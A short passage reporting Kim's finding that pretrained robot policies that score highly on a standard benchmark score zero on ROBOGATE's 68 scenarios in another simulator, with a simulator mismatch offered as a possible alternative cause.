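Kim found a much larger drop. A pretrained robot policy, fine-tuned on a standard benchmark, succeeded in 97.65 per cent of trials on that benchmark but in none of *ROBOGATE*'s 68 scenarios, which run in a different simulator. Six other pretrained policies also scored zero in those scenarios, while a scripted controller completed them all. Kim concludes that benchmark scores don't predict readiness for industrial use. A technical mismatch between the policies and the new simulator could also explain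 the zero scores, but in either case an operator would be wrong to rely on the 97.65 per cent figure.
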